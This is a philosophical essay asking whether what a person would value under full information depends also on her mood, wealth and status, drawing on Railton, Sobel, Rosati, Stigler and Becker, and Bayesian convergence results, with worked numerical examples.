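# Do values depend only on information, or also on wealth, status, mood and activity?

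## What it means to say that values depend on information

Metaethics is the part of philosophy that asks what, if anything, makes a judgement about value correct. On some views, a person should care about what she would care about if she knew the relevant facts and had thought them through. Some people who hold such a view also expect that everyone who did this well enough would end up caring about the same things. An objection to both ideas is that mood, health, money, rank and daily work may also change people's values. If someone comes to care about different things after a pay rise, it is not obvious that she has learned anything.

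A hypothetical woman, Nadia, is poor, anxious and behind on her rent at thirty. She cares above all about keeping her children safe and supporting the few neighbours who support her. She knows that people are starving abroad and believes this is bad, but it hardly affects her emotionally. At thirty-five she has savings and a secure job, and she is cheerful most mornings. She now cares about music and about distant strangers for their own sake, and she feels less loyal to her neighbours. In this example, she has learned nothing in between that is relevant to these changes. She already knew about the famine at thirty, and she still remembers exactly what it was like to fear eviction.

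Both Nadias had the same facts, so we can't decide which set of values has authority for her by asking which Nadia was informed. More facts might change both of them and bring their values closer together, or might leave their values just as far apart.

### Values, information and state

Here, a value is something a person cares about for its own sake, as opposed to a choice she makes or a means she uses. Information is her stock of true beliefs about the world, including the arguments she has followed and her knowledge of what various experiences are like. Her state is everything else about her that can shape her values. It covers mood, bodily condition, wealth, status and activity, as well as the effects of temperament and upbringing apart from what they taught her. An idealization is an imagined improvement of a person, such as giving her more facts, more thought or perhaps more calm.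 A theory that uses an idealization treats the resulting values as authoritative.

Let V(i, s) stand for the values of a person with information i in state s. V(i, s) is better thought of as a weighted list of the things she cares about than as a single number. In Nadia's case, i stays fixed while s changes, and V(i, s) changes with s. This is a non-informational influence, meaning an effect of a person's state on her values that does not depend on her learning anything.

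Except in examples where we stipulate otherwise, a change of circumstances nearly always changes both i and s. Rosati (1995) observes in *Persons, Perspectives, and Full Information Accounts of the Good* that whether we choose, say, a life in the arts or a life in business, we will come to value some of the activities that go with it. Part of that change is learning, as when a painter finds out what painting is like. Part of it may be habituation, and the two are hard to distinguish by observation.

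Some invented numbers show what pulling them apart would involve. Suppose that Nadia's concern for strangers stands at 3 on some scale when she is poor and at 7 when she is secure, and suppose this time that she also travelled and learned things in between. Write i₁ and s₁ for her earlier information and state, and i₂ and s₂ for the later ones. If V now stands for this one weight, the whole change splits into two parts:

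V(i₂, s₂) − V(i₁, s₁) = [V(i₂, s₁) − V(i₁, s₁)] + [V(i₂, s₂) − V(i₂, s₁)]

The first bracket is how much the new knowledge would have changed her values while she was still poor. If it would have brought her from 3 to 5, information accounts for 2 of the 4 points and her state for the other 2. V(i₂, s₁), the values of a poor Nadia who knows what the secure one knows, is hard to determine because nobody ever observed her in that condition. The shares can also differ if we change her state first and then her information, since the same facts may change a rested person's values more than a frightened person's.

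### The accounts under discussion

Reflective theories of value mostly adjust i. On a full-information account, as Norlin (1995) summarises it in a review of Rosati, a person's good is roughly what she would want for herself if she fully grasped, in intellect and in imagination, her situation and the ways her life might go. In the notation, this means raising i to a limit, i*, and taking her values at that point. Critics doubt that one mind could hold all this, but even if it could, there is still the question of what happens to s.

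The Victorian philosopher Sidgwick gave an early version of this idea in *Methods of Ethics*. He considered defining a man's good on the whole as what he would now desire and seek if he accurately foresaw and adequately imagined all the consequences of every course open to him. He thought this was an acceptable meaning of "good", but that adding a dictate of reason would bring it closer to common sense.

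Sidgwick asked for imagination because people drink champagne that they know will disagree with them, foreseeing the bad effects but not feeling them in advance. He specified "now" because some kinds of conduct change what a man is disposed to desire, so that he may live as a contented pig until death and never regret it. Such a life would pass a test of later regret. Sidgwick had noticed that something other than information shifts desire, so he took the verdict of the man as he is before the change. In the notation, this reads most naturally as V(i*, s) with s held at its present setting.

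Richard Brandt, in *A Theory of the Good and the Right* (1979), counted a desire as rational if it would survive what he called cognitive psychotherapy, which Loeb (1995) describes as roughly "maximal criticism and correction by facts and logic". Murphy (1999) notes that Brandt required only established facts, whereas Sidgwick required a perfect forecast. Brandt also barred certain influences from the procedure, including another person's prestige, reward and punishment, and artificially induced feelings. These exclusions come close to ruling out non-informational influences, but they apply only during the procedure, and a person still begins it with a certain level of wealth and in a certain mood.

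The most developed version for the purposes of this objection is in Railton's *Moral Realism* (1986). Railton imagines an ordinary person, A, and an idealized version of him, A+, who has unlimited powers of thought and imagination, complete knowledge of A's constitution, history and circumstances, and faultless reasoning about means. On this account, what is good for A is what A+ would want A to want if A+ were to find himself in A's actual position. Railton's example is Lonnie, a traveller who feels wretched in a foreign country and craves a glass of milk. Lonnie-Plus knows that Lonnie is dehydrated and that milk would make him worse, so he would want Lonnie to want clear fluids instead.

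The objection concerns the state that Lonnie-Plus himself is in while he gives the advice. Lonnie's dehydration rightly shapes the advice, because it is one of the facts that Lonnie-Plus takes into account. But Railton specifies the advisor's knowledge and reasoning, not his mood or wealth. One could say that A+ keeps A's mood and wealth, since we build him out of A. Railton himself grants in a footnote, however, that A+ may be psychologically unable to set aside the desires that come with his own improved condition, and he compares this to an instrument that disturbs what it measures.

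Philosophers still dispute Railton's account. Zhuang (2025), in *An Objection to Railton’s Full-Information Analysis of Non-Moral Value*, argues that it can hardly achieve all the goals Railton set for it. *A Defence of Informed Preference Satisfaction Theories of Welfare* responds to recent critics of a closely related theory, that a person's welfare consists in the satisfaction of her informed preferences.

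The general form of these views is called idealizing subjectivism. It holds that something is valuable for its own sake, relative to a person, if and only if she would have some favourable attitude towards it after a suitable idealization, and that it is valuable because she would have that attitude. The "because" distinguishes this from the view that a well-informed person merely detects a value that doesn't depend on her attitude. Railton fits the form only loosely, since he thinks the facts about Lonnie's body and surroundings both make the fluids good for Lonnie and explain why Lonnie-Plus would want what he wants. The general form does not specify the idealization. Every version includes more facts, and some add coherence or empathy.

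All these accounts face a problem because state, unlike information, has no describable end point. Full information means there are no facts left to learn, but there is no "full mood" or "complete wealth". An advisor has to be in some state, and raising i to its maximum does not determine which. Some theories partly settle this by requiring the advisor to be calm or impartial, but they then need a reason for preferring calm that is not just another piece of information.

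### The argument that informed people would agree

A full-information account does not by itself imply that people would agree, because one person's informed values could differ from another's. To imply agreement, the account needs further assumptions, which can be stated as follows.

1. What a person should value is what she would value if she had full information and reasoned soundly.
2. Full information is the same for everyone. There is one body of facts, and whoever had all of it would have the same i*.
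3. Given full information and sound reasoning, what a person values depends on her information alone: V(i*, s) = V(i*, s′) for any two states s and s′. This is the premise that needs V to depend on i alone. Call it the information-only premise.
4. So all people who had full information and reasoned soundly would value the same things.
5. So there is one set of things that everyone should value.

A further step often follows, to the effect that such agreement would itself be a sign that the values were correct, much as agreement among independent witnesses is a sign that they saw what they describe. (Coherent extrapolated volition, Eliezer Yudkowsky's proposal for what an AI system should aim at, needs at least a partial agreement of this kind.)

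Railton does not argue this way. He says that since people and their surroundings differ, we need not assume that they share the same intrinsic interests, and he expects similar interests only where persons and situations are similar. But he comes close to the information-only premise in another footnote, where he defends the claim that the wants of A+ are definite enough to build a theory on. He observes that people who differ markedly in their desires tend to differ characteristically in their beliefs, and that as their beliefs grow more alike, their desires do too. So if the description of A+ specifies all his beliefs, it may largely determine his desires. Railton rightly calls this "another big 'if'", since we would see the same pattern if circumstances shaped both beliefs and desires. Bankers, for example, have similar beliefs and similar desires, which could be because the beliefs produce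 the desires or because banking produces both.

A familiar objection to the information-only premise is that people start from different basic desires, which no fact could reconcile. If that were the only problem, each person would still have a settled answer about what she would value with full information. The objection from mood and money goes further because it applies within a single life. If V(i*, poor and anxious) differs from V(i*, secure and cheerful), then "what Nadia would value with full information" does not refer to anything until we specify her wealth and mood. This damages premise 1's account of one person's good, as well as the hope that different people would agree.

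Defenders of the premise have two replies. The first is that the premise is only about the limit of full information. It allows a poor person and a rich person with incomplete information to care about quite different things, provided that V(i, s) and V(i, s′) converge as i approaches i*. Anxiety, for example, might change a person's values only by making her attend to fewer of the facts, and the effect would then disappear once she had taken in all of them.

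The other reply is that a change in what someone cares about reflects a change in their information. If the secure Nadia has stopped caring about her neighbours, the defender may say that she no longer vividly grasps what their help meant. Sometimes this will be true, and Sidgwick's champagne drinker shows why a theory needs some such notion of vividness. But if the defender infers a gap in appreciation from every difference in caring, without independent evidence of the gap, the information-only premise becomes true by definition and is no longer a claim about how people would change if they learned more.

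### Three claims that need separate evidence

People who raise the objection often run together three claims:

- State affects values. Some people with the same information care about different things because they are in different states.
- The effect remains under full information. The difference would still be there at i*, after the people concerned had learned everything and thought it over.
- The effect does not make the values truer. Neither state puts its owner in a better position to get value right.

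One can accept that state affects values but deny that the effect remains, as the defender who expects it to disappear does. One can also accept both claims and think that some states improve judgement, so that a person who has slept and eaten values things more nearly as she should. Someone who thinks this doesn't object to the influence of state as such, but wants the idealization to include the states that improve judgement, such as being rested and fed.

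An experiment can test fairly directly whether a person's state affects their values if it changes their mood or money without changing what they know, and measures what they care about as well as what they choose. It is harder to test whether the effect would remain under full information (i*), because nobody has ever had it. The closest available test is to give people in different states more facts and more time, and see whether the gap between their values narrows. If the gap shrinks steadily as information grows, that would favour the information-only premise; if it stays the same size, that would count against it, though extrapolating from a little more information to full information is uncertain. It would also be useful to know whether the people in each group show reflective endorsement, meaning that they still hold the value after thinking it through.

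Measurement can't settle whether a state such as anxiety makes someone's values truer, because that depends on what it means for a value to be true. If values exist independently of our attitudes, anxiety may distort an advisor's judgment of them, as direct sun distorts a thermometer's reading, and we can ask which conditions make the judgment accurate. Idealizing subjectivists hold instead that the advisor's attitudes are what make things valuable. On that view, there is no independent value for the advisor to misjudge, so it is hard to say what the anxiety has distorted.

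## Telling a change of values from a change of choices

Researchers mostly have to infer what people care about from what they do. Economists commonly argue that a change in someone's choices may not reflect a change in her values, because new circumstances can change how best to act on the same values.

### A donor at two incomes

Omar, a hypothetical donor, has an income of y thousand dollars and gives away g thousand. He picks the g, zero or more, that maximizes

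ln(y − g) + 0.02g

The logarithm measures what he gets from the money he keeps, and the 0.02 is how much he cares about each thousand that reaches other people. If he is keeping c thousand, another thousand for himself is worth roughly 1/c to him. This falls below 0.02 once c passes 50, so he keeps the first 50 thousand and gives away the rest. At an income of 30 thousand he gives nothing, and at 80 thousand he gives 30 thousand. His behaviour changes with his income, but the formula stays the same, and so his values do too.

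Ruth has the same formula as Omar when her income is 30. But wealth makes her care less about other people, and by the time her income reaches 80, her weight on giving has dropped to 0.01. This is a change of values. She would now give only what she had above 100, so she gives nothing. Her giving is the same as Omar's when her income is 30, and the same as that of someone whose weight has always been 0.01 when her income is 80.

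Watching the same person at both incomes helps less than one might expect:

| Weight at income 30 | Weight at income 80 | Gift at 30 | Gift at 80 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 0.02 | 0 | 30 |
| 0.005 | 0.02 | 0 | 30 |
| 0.02 | 0.01 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.01 | 0.01 | 0 | 0 |

A person with an income of 30 gives nothing if her weight is below about 0.033, so a researcher can learn very little about the weight from her behaviour at that income. The researcher could learn more by changing the terms. If a sponsor doubles every gift, Omar will keep 25 of an income of 30 and give 5, while someone with the same income and a weight of 0.01 will still give nothing.

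Even then, we can calculate the weight only by assuming that the rest of the formula is right. Suppose a donor gives 10 at an income of 60 and 20 at an income of 80. Under Omar's kind of formula, the donor's weight must have fallen from 0.02 to about 0.017. But a donor who always maximizes ln(y − g) + ln(g + 40) would make the same gifts. His values are fixed, and his giving grows slowly because each further thousand he gives matters less to him than the one before. Even if someone's income changed almost at random, as with a lottery win, we could not tell from the gifts which formula is right.

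### Stable tastes in economics

Stigler and Becker (1977), in *De Gustibus Non Est Disputandum*, wanted economists to use this kind of explanation as far as possible. They preferred to read the maxim in their title as a claim that tastes, like the Rocky Mountains, don't change over time and are the same for everyone, although people usually take it to mean that argument has to stop once a disagreement comes down to taste. On their reading, when behaviour changes, an economist should keep looking for a change in prices or incomes that explains it.

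Their hard case is music. The economist Alfred Marshall had observed that the more good music a man hears, the stronger his taste for it is likely to become, which sounds like a change of taste. Stigler and Becker answer that what the listener wants is music appreciation, M, which he produces from his time, t, and his stock of relevant skill and training, S:

M = M(t, S)

Listening to music adds to S, the stock that helps to produce appreciation. A practised listener therefore gets more appreciation out of an hour, which makes appreciation cheaper for him, so he consumes more of it. His desire for appreciation relative to other things has not changed. The paper treats heroin as the reverse case. The user wants euphoria, but past use runs down the stock that helps to produce it, so the same euphoria takes more heroin. If his demand for euphoria is insensitive enough to its cost, he will use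 more heroin over time while getting less euphoria.

This has testable consequences, so it is more than a relabelling. Stigler and Becker infer, for example, that a tax will reduce addicts' use of a harmfully addictive good relatively little, and their use of a beneficially addictive one relatively a lot. But they say that their general thesis can't be proved directly, and that economists should choose between the two views of taste by which yields more useful results. Usefulness is a good reason to adopt stable tastes as a working assumption, but it is weak evidence that what people care about really is stable, and in ethics we need to know whether it is. As *Prospects for the Elimination of Tastes from Economics and Ethics* (2009) points out, welfare economists use preferences to judge which social arrangements are morally permissible, as well as to predict behaviour.

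Nadia came to care about music for its own sake once she was secure. Stigler and Becker could say that she had always wanted music appreciation but had lacked the time and training to produce it. That may be true, but we would need some sign that she had this desire at thirty, such as envy of people who could go to concerts. Without one, the only reason to believe the desire was constant is that their theory assumes it.

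### When the worth of a thing depends on one's condition

Other economists include the person's condition in the utility function. In a model of state-dependent utility, the worth of an outcome x depends on the state s the person is in when she gets it, so we write u(x, s) instead of u(x). An extra hundred dollars may do more for a woman when she is ill, because she can spend it on taxis and on someone to cook for her. She knows this while she is well, and buys insurance that pays out if she falls ill. Illness changes how useful the money is to her, but her values haven't changed, because whether she is well or ill, she holds the same view of how useful it is in each state.

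Once we allow for this, choices become even harder to interpret. Suppose she is indifferent between a ticket that pays 100 dollars if she falls ill next year and a ticket that pays 100 dollars if she stays well. She may think the two outcomes equally likely and the money equally useful either way. Or she may think she has a one in four chance of falling ill and that the money would be worth three times as much to her if she did. She would still be indifferent, because 0.25 × 3 = 0.75 × 1. Her choice depends on the product of probability and worth, so we can't work out either one from the choice alone.

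Walasek and Brown (2023) reject the assumption, shared by all of these models, that a person weighs every option on one common scale. They propose that people can compare options only in terms of a particular "covering value", which may reflect their goals, motivations or current state. A tired person and a rested one might then compare the same two jobs by different standards, and the economist would have no single u to hold fixed.

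### Why shared evidence brings beliefs together

Mathematicians have proved that beliefs converge under certain conditions, so the premise that values depend only on information would be easier to believe if values behaved like beliefs. David Blackwell and Lester Dubins published the best-known of these results in 1962. It concerns two people who watch the same sequence of events and revise their probabilities by Bayes's rule, the standard rule for updating on evidence. The main condition is that neither person gives probability zero to anything to which the other gives a probability above zero. Each should then be certain that the difference between their forecasts of everything still to come will shrink toward zero.

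Suppose Ana and Ben watch someone toss a coin that may be biased. At the start, Ana puts the chance of heads at 1/4 and Ben puts it at 3/4. For one natural choice of starting beliefs, after n tosses with h heads, Ana's forecast for the next toss is (h + 1)/(n + 4) and Ben's is (h + 3)/(n + 4). The gap between them is 2/(n + 4), however the coin lands. It starts at 0.5, shrinks to 0.1 after 16 tosses and reaches 0.01 after 196. But if Ben had been certain from the start that the coin was fair, no run of heads would have changed his forecast, and with a biased coin his forecast and Ana's would not have converged.

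In standard decision theory, a person ranks an act by adding up the utilities of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. Evidence changes the probabilities, but the theory has no rule for changing the utilities in response to evidence. Two people who have come to assign the same probabilities can therefore still rank the same acts in opposite orders.

Ana and Ben's forecasts converge because each toss bears on both their opinions in the same way. If the coin lands heads, that is evidence for both of them that it is biased towards heads. For values to converge like this, something would have to count for or against caring about distant strangers in the same way for everyone who encountered it. Someone who believes in objective values may think that certain arguments or experiences do this. But that is a claim about values, and she needs to argue for it separately, since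 it doesn't follow from any theorem about beliefs.

### Learning about one's own values

London and Mohseni (2025), in *Learning the Value of Value Learning*, extend decision theory so that an agent can refine her values as well as her beliefs. They use the Jeffrey–Bolker framework, which treats a person's own acts as propositions with a probability and a utility, like any other proposition she considers. Their agent starts with a coarse list of options and can think harder about one of them until she sees two different ways of doing it. In their example, an arborist and a baker both claim a rare orange and at first see only two options, sharing it or fighting over it. After reflecting, they realize that the arborist mainly wants the seeds and the baker mainly wants the rind, so they can share it in a way that suits them both.

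Their central theorem needs two assumptions. One, which they call the refinement reflection principle, is that the agent's present utility for an act equals the utility she expects it to have, on average, after she has thought about it more closely:

U₀(A) = E[U₁(A)]

The other is that she is uncertain how the different versions of the act will compare. London and Mohseni prove that if she then refines one of her best current options, at no cost, she can expect to do strictly better:

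E[V₁] > V₀

Here V₀ is the utility of her best option before refinement and V₁ the utility of her best option afterwards. Suppose A is worth 10 to her, and she expects one version of it to be worth 14 and the other 6, but can't yet say which. If she does A without thinking further, she has an even chance of getting either version, which is worth 10. If she thinks first, she can pick the version worth 14. When thinking takes time or effort, and each round brings a smaller gain than the last, she should stop once the next gain would be worth less to her than the time or effort it takes.

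This gives people a reason to reflect on their values, but not to expect that they will end up agreeing. The arborist and the baker both gain because their refined values differ. If they had both discovered that they wanted the seeds, they would still have the same quarrel.

The theorem also doesn't cover a change like Ruth's if she foresees it. Ruth at 30, thinking about a future in which she has 80, ranks giving 30 above giving nothing, since ln 50 + 0.6 ≈ 4.51 and ln 80 ≈ 4.38. If she knows how wealth will change her values, she is sure that she will then rank giving nothing higher, because with a weight of 0.01 giving 30 is worth only about 4.21. This violates the refinement reflection principle, which requires her to expect her valuation of each option to stay the same on average.

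London and Mohseni explicitly set such cases aside, distinguishing their subject from "transformative" experiences. They say that their results hold because an agent can specify more precisely what she already endorses. The philosopher Richard Pettigrew takes up the changes they leave out. In *Choosing for Changing Selves* (Open for Debate, 2021), he observes that nearly everyone's values change over their lives, and asks how to choose when an option, such as becoming a parent, is likely to change them.

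Unpredictable moods are a harder case, because they can satisfy the principle. Suppose both versions of A are worth 10 by her present values. Tomorrow's mood will make one of them seem worth 14 and the other 6, and she has no idea which. The numbers are the same as before, so the inequality still holds. Waiting gains her 4 by tomorrow's values but nothing by today's. So we can't tell from the mathematics whether she has learned something about her values or just changed mood. London and Mohseni can call the result an improvement because they have already described the change as a refinement.

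### Whether a deeper value always explains the change

The economist Robin Hanson accepts the standard theory, in which people revise only their beliefs. In *Old Folks See Culture Change* he lists apparent changes of value he has seen in his lifetime, including much more parental attention to children and great declines in religion, patriotism and militarism. He adds that he and others his age knew the arguments for the new values long ago and rejected them. If the theory is right, he reasons, these "values" must really be subgoals that people alter to serve deeper, constant values. He considers whether one such deeper value is the respect of our associates, with each of us adopting whatever earns it, but he doesn't commit himself to this.

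Hanson has also claimed that our deepest value is adaption, meaning what biological and cultural evolution favour. He starts from everyday tastes. Someone whose taste in food has shifted over the years can often see what she was responding to all along, such as spiciness, and she takes that to be her underlying preference. A man who has loved music since childhood has no such changes to look back on. He may have forgotten that he took it up in earnest after people praised him for it, and now count music among his fundamental values, although his interest would plausibly fade if the attention stopped. The only basic difference Hanson sees between the two cases is how slow and how visible the changes are. He traces the causes back to the slowest processes, the evolution of DNA and of culture. In *Overcoming Sincere Prestige Bias* he says that adaption need not be our only value, though he thinks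 that no value lasts long unless it is part of a fairly adaptive package.

The musician shows how a person's circumstances can sustain a value without his noticing. It is less clear that he values praise, or reproductive success, more deeply than music. His love of music also depends on his having enough to eat, but nobody would say that he pursues music as a way to get food. To find out whether music is a means to praise, we could offer him the same praise for playing chess. If he would switch without regret, music was a means, but if he would miss it, he cares about music for its own sake, however he came to do so. If he would nevertheless stop caring about it once the applause stopped, his values depend on his status. Reproductive success is an even less likely aim than praise, since couples who use contraception understand that it reduces the number of their descendants.

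If a person's ranking of outcomes changes with her state, we can still describe her values as fixed. Let u(x, s) be the worth she gives to outcome x when she is in state s. Then s changes but the function u does not. We can describe any behaviour this way, so no observation could count against the description, and it tells us nothing about Ruth. Anyone who claims that Ruth's values are fixed in a more interesting sense has to say what she would do if they weren't.

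Thomas Schelling, in a lecture on the Tanner Lectures website (2024), discusses the person who expects values he disapproves of to displace his present ones, and who therefore wants to frustrate his own later preferences. Schelling distinguishes this from ordinary changes of mood and appetite, such as wanting different foods at breakfast and at dinner. Someone eating breakfast doesn't object to what he will want at dinner, and could happily order it now. The distinction suggests a test, which is to compare what a person in one state wants done when she is in another with what she wants once she is there.

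Omar passes this test. At 30 he wants to give nothing now and to give 30 if he ever has 80, and at 80 he agrees with both policies. Ruth has the same plan at 30 but will refuse to carry it out at 80. If she foresees this, she has reason to sign a binding pledge to give 30. By her present formula, she should be willing to pay up to about 6,100 dollars of her later income for it, since ln 43.9 + 0.6 ≈ ln 80. Omar would pay nothing for the pledge because he expects to give the money anyway.

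The test isn't conclusive in either direction. A dieter may lock the fridge because he expects his willpower to fail at midnight, even though he will value his health just as much then. And a person whose values are going to change may not want to bind herself, either because she doesn't foresee the change or because she welcomes it, as people who hope to become parents often do.

Even Ruth's values could be described by a function that never changes, if it included a term for the state she is in when she judges. It would then have one entry for the worth of giving 30 when she has 80, as judged while poor, and another for its worth as judged while rich. But her values still wouldn't depend only on information, because her verdict on the same gift in the same circumstances would vary with her wealth when she judges it. So, like Nadia, she would need an advisor of some specified wealth. Omar's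 advisor could have either income, provided that more facts wouldn't change his formula, because an informed self with 30 would give him the same advice about both incomes as one with 80.

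## Philosophers' arguments that full information leaves values open

Nadia and Ruth know only what ordinary people know, so a defender of the information-only premise can still hope that at i* the facts alone would determine what each of them cares about. Between 1988 and 1995, several philosophers argued that full information would not determine this even for one person. They were criticizing theories of a person's good, and mood and money were not their main concern. But if the facts don't determine a person's desires, something else must, and her state is the obvious candidate.

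### The same facts in different forms

Brandt said more than most philosophers about how a person should take in the facts. *Brandt's Definition of "Good"* (Velleman, 1988) describes Brandt's cognitive psychotherapy, in which a person repeatedly and vividly represents to herself every established fact that would affect only particular desires of hers. The fact that the sun will eventually burn out would presumably be excluded if thinking about it made her listless about everything.

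Velleman objects that the same facts can be represented in different ways, which may move a person differently. Suppose Nadia is learning about a famine. She might study a table of deaths by district, or watch a film about one family and then hear the same figures. Her concern for distant strangers might be 4 after the table and 8 after the film. If both are ways of having the facts, "what she would want if she had the facts" could refer to what she would want after the table or after the film.

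A defender can reply that vivid acquaintance is itself information. Nadia learned from the film what starvation looks like, which someone who had seen only the table wouldn't know. This explains many cases. But suppose Nadia went hungry as a child and remembers it well. She learns nothing about hunger from the film, yet it may still move her more than the table because it keeps her attention on what she already knows. Or suppose she reads in one report that one child in twenty died, and in another that nineteen in twenty survived. Each statement follows from the other, so if one troubles her more, it isn't because she learned more from it.

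Brandt's requirement that facts be presented vividly and repeatedly doesn't settle what a person would value either. A list of facts can be complete, but it is unclear what a completely vivid presentation would be, and repetition can strengthen or weaken a concern. A hospital volunteer may care more about the dying after ten visits and less after a thousand. Brandt would have to specify how often she rehearses each fact, in what form and in what order. These conditions concern how she holds information, and learning more about hospitals would not supply them.

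A more modest reply is that the facts needn't settle everything. One comment on *Against utilitarianism*, an outline of objections to these theories by the pseudonymous writer Gwern, suggests that if some of a person's informed selves recommend one life and some recommend another, we can call the two lives incomparable. Suppose that across all the fair ways of presenting the facts, Nadia's concern for strangers ranges from 4 to 8, her loyalty to her neighbours from 5 to 6, and her interest in music from 1 to 3. Music always comes last, but the theory doesn't rank strangers against neighbours, because their ranges overlap. This reply adds almost no condition besides information, although someone still has to say which presentations are fair. The drawback is that people would have fewer informed values to agree about, and the questions left open may be the ones that divide them.

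### Lives that a person has to live in order to judge

Full information is supposed to include what each of a person's possible lives would be like for her. Rosati calls the ideal behind this a "birds-eye point of view", which would take in all the outlooks she would have in those lives. Sobel (1994) argues in *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being* that the approach is unworkable. According to a summary on the forum LessWrong, co-authored by the pseudonymous crazy88, his main argument depends on the claims that a person can evaluate some lives only by experiencing them, and that experiencing one life can leave her unable to experience another without bias.

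A woman can stay in the valley where she was born or train abroad as a concert pianist, and her advisor learns what each life is like by living it. Part of what the valley would be like for her depends on her never having lived anywhere else. If the advisor lives the pianist's life first and remembers it, the advisor can't then have the life of someone who never left. If the advisor starts in the valley, the concert hall will seem different from how it would to someone who went abroad as a child. The end point of reflection therefore varies with the order of the steps, which is called path dependence. Even ten lives could be tried in 3,628,800 different orders, and no fact about the lives themselves makes one order the right one.

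Sobel thinks the most plausible way round this is amnesia. The advisor lives one life, forgets it, lives the next with a fresh mind, and recovers all the memories at the end. But remembering a life from a very different outlook may be unlike living it. A year of religious devotion may feel like closeness to God while she lives it, but seem touching or absurd when she remembers it among a hundred other years. She would judge every life by whatever outlook the restored memories gave her. Sobel adds that the process might drive her insane. We could stipulate that she stays sane, but perhaps nobody similar enough to the original woman would.

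Rosati raises a similar difficulty. Someone can try both licorice and peach ice cream and compare them, because choosing one doesn't change her tastes. But a life of sympathetic attention to others and a life of resolute obtuseness each cultivate or stifle the sensibilities she would need to appreciate the other. As Norlin puts Rosati's point, an advisor who could fully appreciate both lives would have to be so changeable that she would have no independent personality left with which to prefer one. Norlin objects that this shows only that such an advisor is perplexing to imagine, not that one is impossible. The objection seems fair, since actors and novelists can appreciate very different lives to a small degree, and nobody has shown where the limit lies.

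Loeb shares many of Sobel's doubts and adds that an advisor could need lifetimes to learn enough. Gwern replies that what is difficult for humans needn't be difficult for a sufficiently powerful mind. Gerald Beaulieu similarly argues, in a 1997 master's thesis that Gwern describes, that someone with enough memory could appreciate conflicting viewpoints. These replies may well succeed, but the more powerful the advisor's mind is, the less it resembles the mind of the woman from the valley, and the harder it is to explain why its preferences should determine what is good for her.

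Another option is to accept rough answers. Gwern reports that Stephen Campbell would have the advisor compare lives in pairs, with a point system to break ties, and would accept a ranking that is accurate but not perfectly precise. Gwern also rejects the requirement that the advisor never err. Tolerating imprecision and error makes sense if we use the advisor to learn about a good that exists independently of the advice, as a doctor uses an imperfect scan. In their summary, crazy88 and a co-author distinguish that use from a theory on which the advisor's verdict defines the good, and note that such a theory has to give clear answers in all cases. If the advisor's desires make a life good, the advisor can err only by departing from what some better-placed advisor would want, and Sobel argues that no advisor is well enough placed.

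Anton Tupa, whose 2006 doctoral thesis Gwern also discusses, denies that the advisor has to adopt the viewpoint of each life. He thinks it is enough to have propositional knowledge, such as knowing that the valley is quiet and the woman would be content there, and he doubts that knowledge of what something is like is "evaluative in any important sense". If he is right, the advisor doesn't have to live any of the lives, so the problems of order and forgetting don't arise.

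But a defender can't combine this with the reply that vivid acquaintance is information. The film of the famine gave Nadia more information than the table only if knowing what something is like matters to the verdict. If it does, the advisor needs to know what whole lives are like and faces Sobel's problem again. Otherwise, the table and the film can give her the same relevant facts and still produce different desires, as Velleman says. Sobel himself holds, in *Subjectivism and Idealization* (2009), that we idealize to understand accurately what an option would be like. This is his answer to David Enoch's challenge to explain why anyone who grounds value in desire should idealize at all.

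### One person with several informed selves

Sobel also objects that a person's outlook changes over time, so the informed version of her at thirty and the informed version at sixty may give conflicting advice. This objection does not depend on anyone living more than one life. It comes close to denying the information-only premise outright, because both versions have i*, so any disagreement between them comes from something else that changed in between.

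Suppose the version at thirty scores a devout life at 8 and a secular one at 5, while the version at sixty scores them at 4 and 6. If we add the scores, the devout life wins by 12 to 11. If we count the older version twice because she has thought about it for longer, the secular life wins by 17 to 16. We could instead use the scores from just one age, but any choice of age looks arbitrary. Or we could claim that all the versions would agree, but that assumes what defenders of the information-only premise need to show. Sobel hasn't shown that the versions would disagree, either. His examples make disagreement plausible, and for the most part so do ordinary lives, but ordinary people are far from i*.

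One proposal, which the LessWrong summary takes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, is to let the versions of a person form a parliament. We imagine the person developing from different starting times and along different paths, appoint some of the resulting selves as members, and let them vote and trade with one another. The summary discusses this as a way for an AI system to estimate what someone values, but says it probably would not work as an account of what value is. The parliament does produce a single answer, but that answer depends on the voting rules and on who has a seat, and neither is information that the members lack. The summary also notes that if most of a person's possible lives would drive her insane, choosing members at random could lead to "a vote by the mad".

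In *Well-Being and Changing Preferences*, Bykvist imagines that you are considering marriage. You know that you will prefer being single if you marry, and being married if you stay single. You also know everything else that seems relevant, including how you will feel in either case. Your preference still depends on whether you are married, and more information about marriage won't make the two preferences agree.

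### Why anyone should take the advice

Rosati's other argument is that even if a fully informed version of a person is possible and has a settled view, the actual person may have no reason to listen to it. She holds that a person's good must connect with what that person cares about, a kind of requirement philosophers call internalism. At a minimum, you should care somewhat that you would want something for yourself under the ideal conditions, even if the thing itself doesn't appeal to you.

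Her example, in Norlin's account, is someone who freely points out her friends' faults. The advisor has to empathize with the friends to fully grasp how uncomfortable this makes them. The woman herself may lack this capacity, so an empathetic advisor's wishes may not move her, just as a person who hates chocolate needn't order chocolate pie because an imaginary chocolate-loving self wants her to. Learning the facts has required a change in the learner's emotional make-up, so in the notation, the advisor couldn't reach i* without also changing s.

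Desire theories are attractive partly because of the intuition, described in *Integrity, the Self, and Desire-Based Accounts of the Good*, that the ends by which we evaluate someone's life shouldn't be completely alien to her own. This makes full information a particular problem for them. Murphy quotes a related remark of Sobel's, that the limitations a full-information account removes are part of what shapes our capacity to value as we do. Someone with forty years left may care intensely about finishing one book. A fully informed advisor who had written every book she could have written might not care in the same way.

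Railton's two-step theory is a partial answer. It imagines A+, an idealized, fully informed version of a person A, and asks what A+ would want A to want. This avoids a problem with asking what A+ wants for himself. Shemmer (2011), in *Full Information, Well Being, and Reasonable Desires*, imagines an uneducated labourer whose informed self has learned mathematics and longs to work on difficult theorems. Such work has little to do with a good life for the labourer, and A+ can recognize this and want something else for him. Similarly, an informed self who already knows when a film starts doesn't want to look it up, but would want his uninformed counterpart to do so.

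The two steps don't help with Velleman's or Sobel's arguments, because A+ still has to take in the facts in some form and compare the lives before giving advice. They also don't fully answer Rosati, because the woman who criticizes her friends can understand that the advisor has considered her actual situation and still not care what the advisor wants. Norlin calls it an empirical question whether real people would care, and Rosati herself has doubts about how far the argument goes. In passages Shemmer quotes, she allows that the advisor needn't be the same person in the ordinary sense, provided that the informed standpoint addresses the concerns that led us to seek it. But she also worries that so much change might introduce repugnant character traits.

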